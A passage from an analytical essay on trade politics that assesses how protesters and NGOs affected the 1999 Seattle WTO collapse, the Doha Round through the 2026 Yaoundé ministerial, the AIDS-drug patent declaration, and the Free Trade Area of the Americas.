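The protest movement could also have damaged the summit indirectly, through President Clinton. At 4.50 p.m. on the day of the blockade, Clinton gave a telephone interview from San Francisco to the Seattle Post-Intelligencer. The official American proposal was only that the WTO set up a working group on trade and labour. Clinton went well beyond it, according to the White House transcript, *Remarks by the President in Telephone Interview with Seattle Post-Intelligencer* (1999). He said the group should develop core labour standards, which should then become part of every trade agreement. Eventually, he would favour a system in which "sanctions would come for violating any provision" of such an agreement, though he added that "we've got to do this in steps".

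Under such a system, a country that tolerated child labour could face penalties on its exports, much as if it had broken a promise on tariffs. Governments of poor countries feared that rich ones would use this power to shut out goods made by cheap labour. Clinton acknowledged in the same answer that the strongest opposition came from leaders of developing countries, many of them left-wing, who saw the idea as a scheme by American unions to keep their countries poor. Asked whether they were right, he said he didn't think so, but conceded that "it certainly could be used that way".

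Thailand's commerce minister, Supachai Panitchpakdi, responded that Clinton's stance could lead some ministers "to walk away from any agreement on a new round". Nguyen thought Clinton's remark angered virtually every WTO member. An Indian official said her country was "totally opposed" even to study groups on labour standards and had "no intention of yielding". Robert Litan, an economist at the Brookings Institution, called Clinton's move "a hasty capitulation to domestic political concerns" (PBS NewsHour).

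There is good evidence that the unions influenced the American position. Moon attributes Clinton's support for labour standards to their political pressure. Chakraborty reports that American officials reworked the draft declaration to avoid a backlash from the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, before the 2000 presidential election. Pascal Lamy, the EU's trade commissioner, said afterwards that it had been a mistake to try to launch a round at the start of an American election campaign, when nobody likes to make concessions (PBS NewsHour's *Delegates Reflect After WTO Talks Break Down* (1999)).

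It is much less clear that the demonstrations changed what Clinton wanted. In Geneva eighteen months earlier, he had told the WTO to do more for labour and environmental standards, and the working group was American policy before the Seattle protests began. The unions had influence because his party needed their support in an election. The protests probably did affect what he said that afternoon. The interviewer brought up sanctions after remarking that labour was "a big issue here", and Clinton, who wanted to sound sympathetic to the peaceful marchers, had little room to say no.

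The claim that the interview led to the refusals is only partly supported. On 2 December the African ministers, the Caribbean Community and a group of Latin American and Caribbean countries each announced that they would not join a consensus under the present conditions. None of their three statements, reproduced in Third World Network's *Africa, Caribbean and Latin America protest no democracy in WTO*, mentions labour standards. The ministers objected that others were negotiating without them. "There is no transparency in the proceedings," the African ministers wrote, and accused the organisers of wanting a text "at any cost".

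But the two grievances overlapped. According to Rockwell, the conference gained a working group on labour that members had neither vetted nor approved, over the vehement protests of ministers from developing countries. India's objection was explicitly about labour, and under the consensus rule India alone could have stopped the declaration. India already held that view, as did most of the developing world, but the interview made it harder for the United States to drop the subject quietly in exchange for a deal. Nguyen records speculation that Clinton called the Japanese prime minister on the final afternoon to offer concessions on another subject in return for support on labour. If that is true, the White House was still using its bargaining power on labour standards hours before the collapse.

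### What the marchers and the ministers wanted

Many of the marchers wanted the WTO to adopt labour standards, and many of the governments that refused consensus were determined to keep such standards out. Brazil's foreign minister told the conference that people in rich countries were using charges of "social dumping", meaning exports made cheap by poor working conditions, to tilt the system against developing countries. India's commerce minister, Murasoli Maran, said his country was committed to labour standards but did not think they were the WTO's business. The collapse of the talks froze the proposal for a labour group along with everything else.

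The NGOs were divided on the same question. In *Seattle Debacle*, Khor lists labour and environmental standards among the unwelcome subjects that the major powers were forcing on poor countries, and warns that they could become new ways to keep out Third World products. That put him on the side of the Indian government and against the AFL-CIO. The two camps could march together because neither wanted the proposed round of trade talks.

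In Putnam's terms, the unions shrank the American win-set by making it politically harder for Clinton to accept a round without labour standards. Most developing countries would not accept a round with them. The unions were trying to reshape the agreement, but their pressure helped to block it. They may not have minded much, since having no round was arguably better for them than having one that ignored labour. Outside the county jail, hundreds of protesters cheered and banged drums when they heard the talks had failed (Seattle Post-Intelligencer).

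### A conference in trouble before it opened

By Rockwell's count, members put forward 802 proposals for Seattle between August 1998 and November 1999 and approved none of them. The WTO's own two lists, of 447 and 355 proposals, add up to the same total. For several months during this period the organisation had no director-general, because members could not choose between Moore and Supachai. Rockwell writes that old friends stopped speaking and that ambassadors used procedural tricks to derail talks on subjects they disliked. Members finally gave each candidate a three-year term, with Moore first.

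The draft declaration that reached Seattle had more than 400 passages in square brackets, which mark wording that members have not agreed on. On 23 November, a week before the blockade, negotiators in Geneva gave up trying to write a declaration in advance (Odessey 1999, in *Barshefsky Predicts Successful Outcome for WTO*). Ministers then had four days to resolve disagreements that their ambassadors had worked on for more than a year.

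Farm subsidies were one of the largest disputes. The United States and other farm exporters wanted to end export subsidies, while the EU would only reduce them. Towards the end the Americans showed some willingness to accept reductions, but by then the EU, with Japan's support, had stiffened its terms, and the agriculture talks broke down. The United States was isolated over anti-dumping duties, which a country imposes on imports sold below their price in the exporting country. Japan and most other members wanted to review the rules on them because they thought American officials abused them. Clinton had ruled out giving up the American laws in the same interview in which he mentioned sanctions. Many developing countries, led by India, also wanted to revisit their obligations from the previous round before taking on new ones.

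Against advice, Barshefsky both chaired the conference and led the American delegation, which made matters worse. Many ministers concluded that she was giving American demands more time than subjects on which the United States was on the defensive, such as anti-dumping. She had promised to work through groups open to every delegation, but she reserved the right to call "green room" meetings, which are small, invitation-only meetings named after a room in Geneva. By the end, some 20 to 40 ministers were negotiating in these meetings while delegates from about a hundred countries waited outside. An Egyptian negotiator said the organisers were "treating us like animals". The time lost to the blockade may have made small meetings more tempting, and so contributed a little to the exclusion. But green rooms had been normal practice for years and had already caused resentment in Geneva.

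Rockwell has an obvious motive to deny the protesters credit, but he is more believable because he blames his own organisation and its members. He said in 2009 that the meeting "would have failed wherever it had been held". Khor, who had the opposite motive, reached a similar conclusion. He was proud that the protesters had made themselves heard, but thought the more basic cause of the collapse was that developing countries had been excluded and revolted. Bayne (2000), in *Why Did Seattle Fail?*, considers disruption by NGOs, the WTO's weakness as an organisation and government errors, and blames governments most. The trade experts at the American intelligence conference agreed that the meeting would have failed even without the demonstrations (National Intelligence Council, *Prospects for WTO Trade Negotiations After Seattle*, 2000).

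### Why failure was affordable

Many trade negotiations look hopeless a few days before they succeed, so the long list of disputes does not fully explain why nobody gave way at Seattle. The political scientist John Odell compared that deadlock with the Doha meeting of November 2001, where ministers did launch a round. *Three islands of knowledge about negotiation in international organizations* (Odell, 2010) summarises his argument. Like Putnam, he thinks that the fallback limits what negotiators will accept, but he focuses on how it changes during the talks. Negotiators become more willing to look for terms that suit both sides when their fallback gets worse, or seems to, and they hold to their demands when it improves. Odell found that such changes were common in the WTO and were probably critical to breaking deadlocks. Fraga (2016) tested his hypotheses on two later WTO conferences and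 confirmed the link between a worse fallback and more flexible bargaining.

Almost every government in Seattle could tolerate leaving without a new round of trade talks. Existing agreements already required talks on agriculture and services to begin on 1 January 2000, with or without a declaration. The United States could pursue regional and bilateral deals instead. Its exporters were not pushing hard for a round while the economy was booming, and Clinton still lacked the guarantee of a yes-or-no vote in Congress that he had failed to win in 1997. After the talks collapsed, the French foreign minister said that having no result was preferable to a bad agreement. Many poor countries avoided new obligations because no round began.

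By 2001 a second failure would have called the WTO's future into question, so governments had more reason to compromise. If Odell is right, the embarrassment of Seattle made it easier to launch a new round of trade talks, the opposite of what opponents of a round had wanted.

### The delay and the politics that followed

The blockade probably did not affect the outcome of the meeting. Union pressure contributed by aggravating one of the disputes, but the quarrels over farming and anti-dumping would very likely have led to the same outcome without it.

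The round began two years late, but the campaign caused little of that delay. The 1999 meeting failed just before an American election year, which made a quick restart unlikely. Sinclair (2000), in *The WTO*, an analysis for a Canadian research institute critical of the organisation, predicted in January 2000 that a new mandate was not realistic before late 2001. The same would have been true if the conference had failed without any protesters outside. The delay also mattered less than it seemed to. The first special sessions on services and agriculture took place in February and March 2000 (WTO's *Trade negotiations begin on agriculture and services* (2000)), and according to an article in Policy Options, much of the negotiating work planned for Seattle went ahead anyway. At most, the campaign delayed talks on the other subjects, such as industrial tariffs and investment.

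The protest's effect on later trade politics was larger, though harder to measure. Rockwell gives the activists little credit for the summit's collapse, but he thinks they changed how people talk about trade, and that political support for trade declined gradually and then steeply. This is a concession to his opponents, but a decline over 25 years has many possible causes, and it was not visible at first. The campaigners next opposed a bill to give China permanent normal trading terms with the United States, and Congress passed it within a year.

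Seattle had a quicker effect on the people who had been there. NGOs began to treat the WTO as a main target, and experts at the intelligence conference reported that NGOs and developing countries both now believed they could block its decisions. Only the countries had the power to do so, and Pakistan was already leading a group of them that wanted to delay deadlines for trade reform. It was encouraged by what it saw as its successful resistance to the Americans on labour and the environment.

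## The Doha Round, 2001–2026: campaigners and governments that could refuse consensus

In November 2001 ministers met in Doha, Qatar, and launched the round of trade talks they had failed to launch in Seattle. They called it the Doha Development Agenda and promised to put the needs of poor countries at its centre, but they have never finished it. Campaigners who disliked the agenda had an advantage they had lacked against the MAI, because dozens of governments already shared their objections and any one of them could refuse consensus.

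Many of these governments found their veto hard to use. Some had only one or two diplomats in Geneva to follow dozens of negotiations, and a minister cannot easily oppose a draft his staff has not had time to study. Poor countries were also reluctant to object alone. NGOs could help with both problems. Their lawyers and economists analysed drafts for delegations, and their publicity in rich countries made it embarrassing for governments there to punish a poor country for objecting. They also described technical disputes in moral terms, so a government protecting its own interests could say it was protecting the sick or the hungry.

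This partnership makes the campaigners' influence hard to measure, because a government with its own reasons to refuse might have refused anyway. The campaign mattered only if it brought in governments that would otherwise have stayed silent, or changed what governments demanded.

### Patents and AIDS drugs

At the Doha meeting, a campaign reshaped the rules on drug patents. The WTO's intellectual property agreement, TRIPS, took effect in 1995 and requires members to grant patents of at least 20 years on inventions, including medicines. Many developing countries had previously refused to patent medicines, which let their own companies sell cheap copies. TRIPS gave these countries extra time to change their laws, in some cases until 2005.

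Governments could still issue a compulsory licence, which lets another company make a patented drug without the owner's consent in return for a payment. They could also allow parallel imports, which means buying the owner's own product from a country where it sells for less. But the wording was vague about when they could do either, and drug companies and American trade officials pressured countries that tried.

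By the late 1990s combinations of drugs had made HIV treatable, at a cost of more than $10,000 a year per patient. Few of the millions of infected people in Africa could get them. In 1998 about 40 drug companies sued the South African government over a law meant to make medicines cheaper, and the United States pressed South Africa to change it. American AIDS activists began disrupting Vice-President Al Gore's presidential campaign events in the summer of 1999, and within months the administration eased its pressure. In February 2001 Cipla, an Indian maker of generic drugs, offered a three-drug combination to the charity Doctors Without Borders for $350 a year, which showed publicly how far the usual price exceeded the cost of production.

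The companies dropped their lawsuit that April. In *“Rights” and wrongs*, Forman (2008) argues that the case and the public anger about it transformed the world's approach to AIDS treatment in sub-Saharan Africa.

The African Group, which negotiates for the WTO's African members, requested a special meeting on medicines, held in June 2001. By September the group was working with Brazil, India and others on a declaration that nothing in TRIPS should prevent a government from protecting public health. NGOs supplied legal advice, and the Quakers' office in Geneva brought delegates together with patent experts. The United States and Switzerland, home to many of the largest drug companies, wanted a much narrower statement.

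In October, a month before the Doha meeting, people in the United States began dying from anthrax sent in letters. The German company Bayer held the patent on ciprofloxacin, the best-known treatment. Canada's health ministry ordered a generic version without Bayer's permission and then backed down. The American health secretary threatened to override the patent unless Bayer cut its price, and Bayer did. The United States had discouraged African governments from overriding drug patents during an AIDS epidemic that killed well over a million people a year, but threatened to override one itself after three anthrax deaths.

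Campaigners explained the issue to reporters. *Access to Medicines and the Doha WTO*, a Doctors Without Borders briefing for journalists covering the meeting, featured the charity's own patent specialist alongside James Love of the Consumer Project on Technology and an activist from the AIDS group ACT UP.

The ministers declared that members "can and should" interpret TRIPS in a way that supports public health and access to medicines for all. They confirmed that each government may decide on what grounds to issue compulsory licences and what counts as a national emergency, and may set its own policy on parallel imports. The declaration changed the obligations of the least developed countries by giving them until 2016 to start enforcing patents on medicines, but most of it only clarified existing rules. The clarification was still useful because the threats had relied on ambiguity in those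 rules.

Susan Sell and John Odell's *Reframing the Issue* tries to explain how "a coalition lacking obvious power achieved significant, unexpected gains" against large companies and their home governments. They attribute much of this success to framing. The companies had presented copying as theft, but the coalition persuaded newspapers in rich countries to treat patents as a matter of life and death, which made it politically risky for Western politicians to take a hard line. The coalition also stayed together when the United States offered concessions only to the poorest and African countries, which would have isolated Brazil and India.

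The coalition was stronger than it looked because African governments could have blocked a new round, which the United States and the EU badly wanted after the failure in Seattle and the attacks of 11 September two months earlier. African governments agreed to the round partly in return for the declaration on medicines. The campaign did not create their bargaining power, but it probably explains why they used it to get cheaper medicines and why the United States found the demand so hard to refuse. Without the campaign, they might have settled for more aid or a vaguer promise. This was awkward for the NGOs that had opposed any new round, since their success on medicines helped to launch one.

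The declaration still left compulsory licences of little use to countries without drug factories, because the licences were mainly for supplying the domestic market. In December 2002 the United States alone refused a compromise on exports to these countries, because it wanted to limit the deal to a short list of diseases. The consensus rule thus helped the United States, the drug industry's main ally, as much as it had helped the African Group. In August 2003 members agreed on an export procedure, but it was so cumbersome that over the next two decades only Canada and Rwanda completed a shipment under it.

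### Cancún and the Singapore issues

The next ministerial conference opened in Cancún, Mexico, two weeks later. Ministers had to decide whether to begin negotiations on foreign investment, competition policy, transparency in government purchasing, and trade facilitation (simplifying customs procedures). Diplomats called these the "Singapore issues", after the city where ministers had set up working groups on them in 1996. The EU, supported by Japan and South Korea, wanted rules on all four, including investment, the subject of the failed MAI.

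At Doha, India's commerce minister, Murasoli Maran, held out until the other ministers accepted that these talks could begin only by "explicit consensus". The chairman confirmed that any single member could prevent them. India, which had resisted WTO rules on investment since the 1990s, therefore had a written veto two years before Cancún.

NGOs spent those two years presenting their arguments against the MAI to African and Asian governments. Third World Network, Oxfam and others held briefings in Geneva and national capitals. By the time of the conference, around 70 developing countries had come out against starting negotiations.

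Cotton became the moral symbol of the dispute. Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali grow it cheaply, but American subsidies encouraged extra production that pushed down the world price. Oxfam calculated that the United States had paid its 25,000 cotton farmers almost $4 billion in a year, more than Burkina Faso's entire economic output. With help from the IDEAS Centre, a non-profit adviser in Geneva, the four governments asked the WTO to phase out cotton subsidies and to compensate their countries in the meantime. The draft declaration of 13 September promised neither, and instead proposed that international agencies help the region diversify away from cotton. African ministers, who had asked for a fair price for the crop their farmers grew best, were furious.

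The governments of developing countries had also formed new coalitions, which made individual objectors harder to isolate. Brazil, India, China and others created the G20 (not the summit of large economies that now uses the name) in August 2003, after the United States and the EU presented a joint plan that would have let them keep much of their own farm support. The G90 combined the African Union, the least developed countries and a group of former European colonies in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Campaigners welcomed both groups but did not create them.

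On 14 September, the last day, the chairman, Mexico's foreign minister Luis Ernesto Derbez, took up the four Singapore issues before agriculture. Pascal Lamy, for the EU, offered to drop two of them, investment and competition. The African governments still refused to begin talks on any of the four, while South Korea insisted on all of them. Derbez concluded that no consensus was possible and closed the conference, although people often describe its end as a walkout by poor countries. A Kenyan delegate did leave the room, but to tell reporters that the talks had collapsed.

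The campaign probably did not decide whether the conference failed, because governments were also far apart on agriculture, which they had not yet discussed that day. It had more influence on the Singapore issues. India could have blocked investment rules by itself, but it might have traded its objection for a better deal on farming. The United States and the EU would have found it much harder to win over a large bloc of governments that rejected the subject outright, and NGOs had done a good deal to inform those governments and keep them from giving way. The best evidence is that Lamy offered to drop investment rules while the talks were still under way, after the EU had pressed for them for seven years. The offer was easier to make because European companies had never lobbied hard for the rules.

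Members did not settle the round's final agenda until mid-2004, when they adopted the July Package (Evenett 2013, *The Doha Round Impasse*). They dropped investment, competition and government purchasing but opened negotiations on customs procedures, which led to the Trade Facilitation Agreement of 2013. NGOs had helped to block rules on the three dropped subjects, but the round continued without those rules.

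### Why the round stalled

In July 2008 ministers spent nine days in Geneva trying to settle the main terms on farm and industrial trade. Lamy, by then the WTO's director-general, estimated that they had resolved 80% of the questions. But the round was a "single undertaking", meaning nothing would take effect until members had agreed on everything. The talks broke down over a special safeguard that would let developing countries raise tariffs temporarily when farm imports surged. Under Lamy's compromise, a country could exceed its old tariff ceiling once imports were 40% above their recent average. India, supported by China, wanted a lower threshold. The United States feared that governments would use the safeguard to restrict ordinary growth in trade.

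NGOs and farmers' groups had campaigned for a strong safeguard, and India's commerce minister, Kamal Nath, used the same language as they did about the livelihoods of poor farmers. He also had strong reasons of his own to refuse. About half of India's workers depended on farming, a general election was less than a year away, and his government faced a confidence vote in parliament during the talks. Nath would very probably have refused even if no NGO had taken up the issue.

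Evenett, an economist, thinks the round was in trouble for deeper reasons. He treats it as a two-level game, as Putnam described, between a rich "North" and a developing "South", and asks why there was no longer a deal that both could ratify. Part of his answer is that members had agreed to help poor countries by letting them cut their tariffs by less than rich ones. Evenett models this as a rule that the North must cut at least twice as much as the South. Suppose the North cuts its tariffs by 6 percentage points. The rule then limits the South's cut to 3. If the North's parliaments want at least 4 points in return, no deal is possible, even if the South was willing to cut by 4.

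WTO members negotiate over tariff ceilings, which made this worse. Many developing countries charged far less than their ceilings allowed because they had already lowered tariffs on their own. If a country has a ceiling of 20% but charges 10%, halving the ceiling changes nothing at the border. In Evenett's example, the North wants a 3-point cut in the tariff its exporters pay, but the ceiling is 5 points higher than that tariff, so it has to demand an 8-point cut in the ceiling. Lower ceilings have some value because they limit how far later governments can raise tariffs, but exporters gave this little weight. The American manufacturers' association wrote in 2010 that the proposed cuts were "not likely to generate large new trade flows".

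India and Brazil had the same complaint about farm subsidies. In 2007 the United States offered to cap its subsidies at $17 billion a year, although it was then paying about $11 billion.

Companies also had less need of an agreement. The EU's exports grew by 12% a year from 2001 to 2007, after falling by 2% a year during the previous round, and exporters who could barely fill their existing orders had little reason to lobby for more. Business had also lost interest in the MAI, partly because of a hostile campaign, but in the Doha Round the export boom was enough to make it lose interest.

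Other economists point to different obstacles. In Evenett's summary, Hufbauer and Schott call the single undertaking the round's "fatal flaw", while Bagwell and Staiger argue that rich countries had little left to offer because their industrial tariffs were already low. Wolfe blames the 2008 breakdown on too little time to prepare ministers for hard decisions. Evenett doubts that China's rapid growth, a popular explanation, was an independent cause.

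None of these explanations relies on campaigners. Campaigners may still have mattered, because Evenett's model takes each parliament's demands as given, and campaigns may have helped to shape those demands. But the changes he cites are mostly elections, the expiry of the American president's special negotiating authority and the export boom. It is hard to find a case after 2003 in which a campaign dissuaded a government that had been ready to conclude the round.

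In Nairobi in December 2015, ministers recorded that many members still supported the Doha mandates and others did not. They also agreed to abolish farm export subsidies, which Oxfam and other NGOs had opposed for years. Exporting countries such as Brazil and Australia had also opposed them, and the EU, once by far the largest user, had almost stopped paying them.

The cotton campaign had one of the most sympathetic causes of the round but achieved much less. West African governments could refuse a new trade agreement, but the United States did not need their consent to go on subsidising its farmers. Brazil did better by winning a WTO case against the subsidies, which the United States settled in 2014 by paying $300 million to Brazil's cotton industry. African growers got nothing from the settlement. In SEATINI Uganda's *Conclusion of WTO 14th Ministerial Conference in Yaoundé* (2026), a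 collection of African NGOs' reactions, a union representative still complained that ministers had set the cotton question aside.

### Yaoundé and the ban on digital duties

When ministers met in Yaoundé in March 2026, they had to decide whether to renew the ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, which covers downloaded books and possibly streaming, and whether to approve a plan for discussing reform of the WTO. Nobody expected them to finish the Doha Round. In a joint statement, Our World Is Not For Sale, an international network of NGOs, called for the ban to expire so that developing countries could tax digital imports (Jaramogi 2026, *Global Civil Society Groups Urge WTO to Reject ‘Reform’ Agenda*). It also urged members to reject the reform plan, which it saw as a way for rich countries to take control of the organisation. *WTO e-commerce Moratorium*, from the International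 Chamber of Commerce (ICC), reports that 236 business organisations appealed for the ban to be renewed.

The ban lapsed and the ministers did not adopt the plan. Governments agree that the talks broke down over how long to extend the ban, but they blame one another. The United States had asked for a permanent ban. According to the US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), 164 members had agreed to extend the ban to the end of 2030, but Brazil and Türkiye blocked the extension.

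William Reinsch, a former American official, divides the blame more evenly in CSIS's *World Trade Organization Ministerial Post-Mortem*. Brazil and Türkiye would accept only the customary two years, which the United States rejected as merely the status quo. Several delegates told Kanth (2026) that the Americans had bullied poor countries and neglected every other subject for the sake of the ban (*MC14*, distributed by Third World Network). A Brazilian diplomat complained that "the United States wanted the sky", according to The Star's *WTO talks hit deadlock on eCommerce duties* (2026). Brazil may have been more flexible than either side suggests. The German broadcaster DW reports that Brazil offered four years with a review halfway through, but found too little support.

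These accounts can be reconciled. Brazil and Türkiye could veto a long extension, the United States could veto a short one, and each did. Reinsch says the administration turned down 40% of what it wanted and got nothing. Losing the ban was much worse for the United States than for Brazil, which could manage without it, because American technology companies were the most likely to pay the new duties.

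Reinsch suspects that Brazil was retaliating for President Trump's tariffs, which had targeted it in particular, although Brazil cited the lack of progress on agriculture. Kanth's sources say that Türkiye also wanted results on agriculture in return for a longer ban. India had opposed the ban for years, but it was negotiating a trade deal with Washington and reportedly accepted a four-year extension under pressure.

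None of this required a campaign. The NGOs wanted the ban to end, whereas Brazil was willing to renew it for two years. The NGOs' arguments about lost revenue may have made developing countries more reluctant to accept a permanent ban, but finance ministries had an obvious interest in that revenue anyway. In its *Press Memo*, Public Citizen, which had staff in Yaoundé, blames the lapse on the Trump administration's "intransigence". It had a motive to criticise Trump, but it could also have claimed a victory for campaigners there and did not.

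The campaigners had little opportunity to apply pressure at the conference. The night before it opened, the WTO's secretariat told them that they could not demonstrate or hold up signs, even silently. Writing for Third World Network, Goh (2026) says in *Silenced in Yaoundé* that this broke an earlier assurance. Campaigners could still hand out leaflets and talk to delegates. The ministers failed to agree even without protests in the building.

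The collapse also ended a temporary rule that campaigners valued, which had stopped members from bringing "non-violation" complaints in disputes over intellectual property. Developing countries had linked this rule to the ban, and the two lapsed together. A non-violation complaint targets a policy that breaks no WTO rule but deprives another country of benefits it had expected. A government could try to use one against a compulsory licence that is legal under TRIPS. Public Citizen warned that poor countries might lose an important tool for obtaining medicines. In May, the American ambassador told the *WTO General Council Meeting* (Barloon 2026) that members were now free to bring such complaints.

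### India's refusal on investment

Investment had returned to the WTO in a milder form, the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement, which would have governments publish their rules for investors and simplify their permits. It leaves out the features that made the MAI so contentious, including the right of investors to sue governments. According to IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*, 129 members asked to add it to the WTO's rulebook. Türkiye withdrew its objection at the opening session, which left India as the only opponent. India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal (2026), invoked Gandhi and said India "showed the courage to stand alone".

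Many NGOs, including Public Citizen, welcomed the agreement's failure. A Third World Network campaigner quoted by SEATINI Uganda warned African countries against investment rules with "adversarial arbitrations", although the agreement gives investors no right to arbitration. NGOs also shared India's fear that the agreement would set a precedent for deals among smaller groups.

But this time the NGOs disagreed with most poor countries' governments. By September, 131 members supported the agreement, including 94 developing countries, 29 of them least developed, according to Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026). NGOs had strengthened a large bloc of poor governments at Cancún, but in Yaoundé they were applauding one large government that had opposed such agreements for years and did not need their help. Lowy Institute's *What is India's game at the WTO?* (2026)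 suggests that India was seeking leverage in other disputes.

India may be softening its resistance to WTO agreements among only some members. On 16 September it circulated principles for accepting them, days after a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies had called for ways to bring such agreements into the WTO. China, a BRICS member, opposes India's resistance. Trade β Blog reports that experts disagree about whether India is preparing to give way or only wants to look more conciliatory.

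Diplomats in Geneva have not revived the ban either. In May Türkiye dropped its objection to a temporary extension but Brazil did not, according to Geneva Watch's *MC14 Decisions Postponed to July GC Meeting* (2026). The United States then withdrew its compromise offer and, with more than a dozen other members, promised not to charge one another duties. The WTO's General Council, which acts for the ministers between conferences, met again in October and took no decision on the ban or on reform (Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*).

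Peter Ungphakorn, a former WTO official, was not surprised, and writes in Trade β Blog's *Subscriber note. Taking stock* (2026) that governments are too busy with wars, energy prices and changing tariffs to make concessions that would cause trouble at home. At the end of November the director-general told members that substantive talks had not resumed in any area of the negotiations, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). The next ministerial conference is due in 2028.

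## How elections and parliaments stopped agreements in the Americas and Europe

In the Doha Round, campaigners worked mostly with governments that already disliked what they were being offered. In the Americas and Europe, they also put pressure on politicians through voters. Most people never hear of a trade agreement while governments are negotiating it, so politicians risk little by approving one on the advice of ministries and business associations. If a campaign makes the agreement well known and disliked, politicians may lose votes by approving it. They may then change their position, or lose their seats to candidates who already hold a different one.

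A campaign can stop an agreement without winning over a majority. Suppose 60% of voters mildly favour an agreement but would never choose a party because of it, while 5% dislike it enough to switch parties. A politician in a close race will worry more about the 5%.

But campaigns can stop agreements this way only if elected politicians have a say in the decision. *The connection between parliamentary and extra-parliamentary opposition in the EU* (Crespy and Parks 2017) compares several European protest movements. In 2011 protesters occupied squares in many cities to oppose austerity. Governments were settling those policies among themselves, the European Parliament had little say, and the protests did not change EU decisions. The next year, protests helped defeat an anti-counterfeiting treaty on which the Parliament had a vote.

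### The Free Trade Area of the Americas

In December 1994 the leaders of 34 countries, every one in the Americas except Cuba, met in Miami and agreed to create a Free Trade Area of the Americas (FTAA) by 2005. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) had taken effect that January, and the United States wanted to extend similar rules, including the right of foreign investors to sue governments, to the whole hemisphere.

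Trade unions and indigenous, environmental, women's and student groups from across the continent opposed the Free Trade Area of the Americas through the Hemispheric Social Alliance. The alliance began to form at a meeting in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, in 1997. Common Dreams' *Corporate Power Doesn't Always Win*, a sympathetic account, says the alliance stayed united because members concentrated on what they agreed on and left the rest open for discussion. The alliance held "People's Summits" alongside the official meetings and wrote its own plan for integrating the continent. It also ran a campaign called "Liberate the Text" to demand the draft agreement, and the governments published a draft in July 2001.

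In Brazil about 60 organisations, including the Catholic bishops' conference, the main trade union federation and the landless workers' movement, launched a national campaign in 2002. In the first week of September, a month before the presidential election, some 120,000 volunteers ran an unofficial referendum. *Democracia participativa e processo decisório de políticas públicas* (de Almeida Midlej e Silva, 2013) reports that 10,234,143 people voted, and that 98% of them said Brazil should not sign the agreement. Almost 96% wanted Brazil to leave the talks.

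These percentages are weak evidence of Brazilian opinion, because opponents organised the vote and were the most likely to take part. The turnout is more impressive, because nearly a tenth of the electorate voted voluntarily on a subject that few people had heard of a year earlier.

In October, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won the presidency. As a candidate he had called the FTAA annexation rather than integration. The new secretary-general of the foreign ministry, Samuel Pinheiro Guimarães, had publicly opposed the agreement and was one of the campaign's intellectual mentors. Yet the government ignored demands for an official referendum and stayed in the talks, which Brazil was by then chairing jointly with the United States. It let campaigners attend the ministerial meetings, but they could not speak or vote. Campaigners also asked sympathetic members of Congress to form a group "against the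 FTAA", but the resulting group was set up to monitor the negotiations instead.

De Almeida Midlej e Silva interviewed 60 of the campaigners and one diplomat, and concluded that the campaign did not directly determine the outcome. Most of the campaigners gave the main credit to Brazilian foreign policy, which they thought the referendum and Lula's election had influenced. A few, including those who had followed the negotiations most closely, believed that Brazil's farm exporters had realised they would gain little from the terms on offer. They thought the government might have signed if the United States had made concessions on farm subsidies. Their view deserves extra weight because it gives their own movement less credit.

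Some interviewees also thought the government used the ten million votes to resist American pressure when it wanted to. This would be an example of the tactic Putnam described, in which a negotiator cites opposition at home to get better terms. It may have been the referendum's most practical effect.

### Brazil's interests and American farm policy

Brazil resisted a hemispheric trade agreement before any campaign against one existed. Teixeira's *Brazil and the institutionalization of South America* traces this resistance through four administrations with different political outlooks. In the early 1990s Brazil insisted on negotiating jointly with Argentina, Paraguay and Uruguay, its partners in the new trade bloc Mercosur, and in 1993 it proposed a free trade area for South America alone. Its governments wanted to lead the region and feared that the United States would absorb their bloc.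 In 2001 Fernando Henrique Cardoso, Lula's predecessor, said that Mercosur was Brazil's destiny, while the Free Trade Area of the Americas (FTAA) was an option.

At first Brazil was almost isolated. Argentina and Chile were eager for an agreement with the United States, and Bolivia wanted to bring the deadline forward to 2000. Brazil could not refuse to negotiate, so it played for time, and the United States made this easier. From 1994 to 2002 American presidents had no guarantee that Congress would hold a yes-or-no vote on trade agreements. Chile had expected to join NAFTA, but it tired of waiting and became an associate member of Mercosur in 1996. The United States had organised a rescue for Mexico when its currency collapsed in 1994, but it did little for Argentina in the crisis of 2001–02, and Argentina moved closer to Brazil. When Congress restored the guarantee, President George W.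 Bush used it for deals with individual countries.

*Revisiting the Brazilian Role in the Formation Process of the FTAA* argues that Cardoso's government had already been moderately obstructing the talks, and that Lula's did so more vocally and effectively. If so, the 2002 election changed Brazil's tactics more than its aims.

Farming was probably the hardest subject to settle. Brazil, one of the world's most competitive producers of sugar, soya, beef and orange juice, wanted the United States to cut its farm subsidies. But a subsidy cannot easily be cut for one region alone. A payment to a soya farmer in Iowa lowers the price everywhere, so European farmers would have benefited from an American cut without their governments giving up anything in return. The United States therefore insisted on discussing subsidies at the WTO, along with its anti-dumping laws. Brazil replied that the subjects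 it found most difficult, such as investment, patents and government purchasing, should go there too, which left both sides with much less to offer.

In November 2003, two months after the WTO's conference in Cancún collapsed, trade ministers met in Miami and accepted Brazil's proposal for a reduced FTAA, in which each country could choose how many obligations to take on. People called it "FTAA lite". A Latin American negotiator quoted in ALAI's *Original FTAA vision scrapped as people pour into Miami* said the alternative for the Americans was another Cancún. The ministers never met again, and the January 2005 deadline passed without an agreement.

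The FTAA was therefore close to dead when the leaders met in Mar del Plata, Argentina, on 4 and 5 November 2005. Twenty-nine governments wanted to resume the negotiations. Venezuela and the four Mercosur countries refused, and the final declaration recorded both positions. Lula told the summit that it made no sense to talk of free trade while huge farm subsidies persisted. Across the city, the Hemispheric Social Alliance and an Argentine coalition were holding another People's Summit, as Common Dreams (2005) reported. Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, wanted a hemisphere-wide referendum and told a rally in a football stadium that they had come to bury the FTAA.

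Alberto Arroyo, of a Mexican campaign network, overstates the movements' role when he disputes that left-wing governments defeated the FTAA because "it was the movements that brought these governments to power" (Common Dreams). Argentina elected Néstor Kirchner in 2003 after an economic collapse, and Brazil had elected Lula during a currency crisis, when unemployment was high. Voters were rejecting a decade of free-market policies, of which the FTAA was one part, though campaigners helped make it a symbol of the rest.

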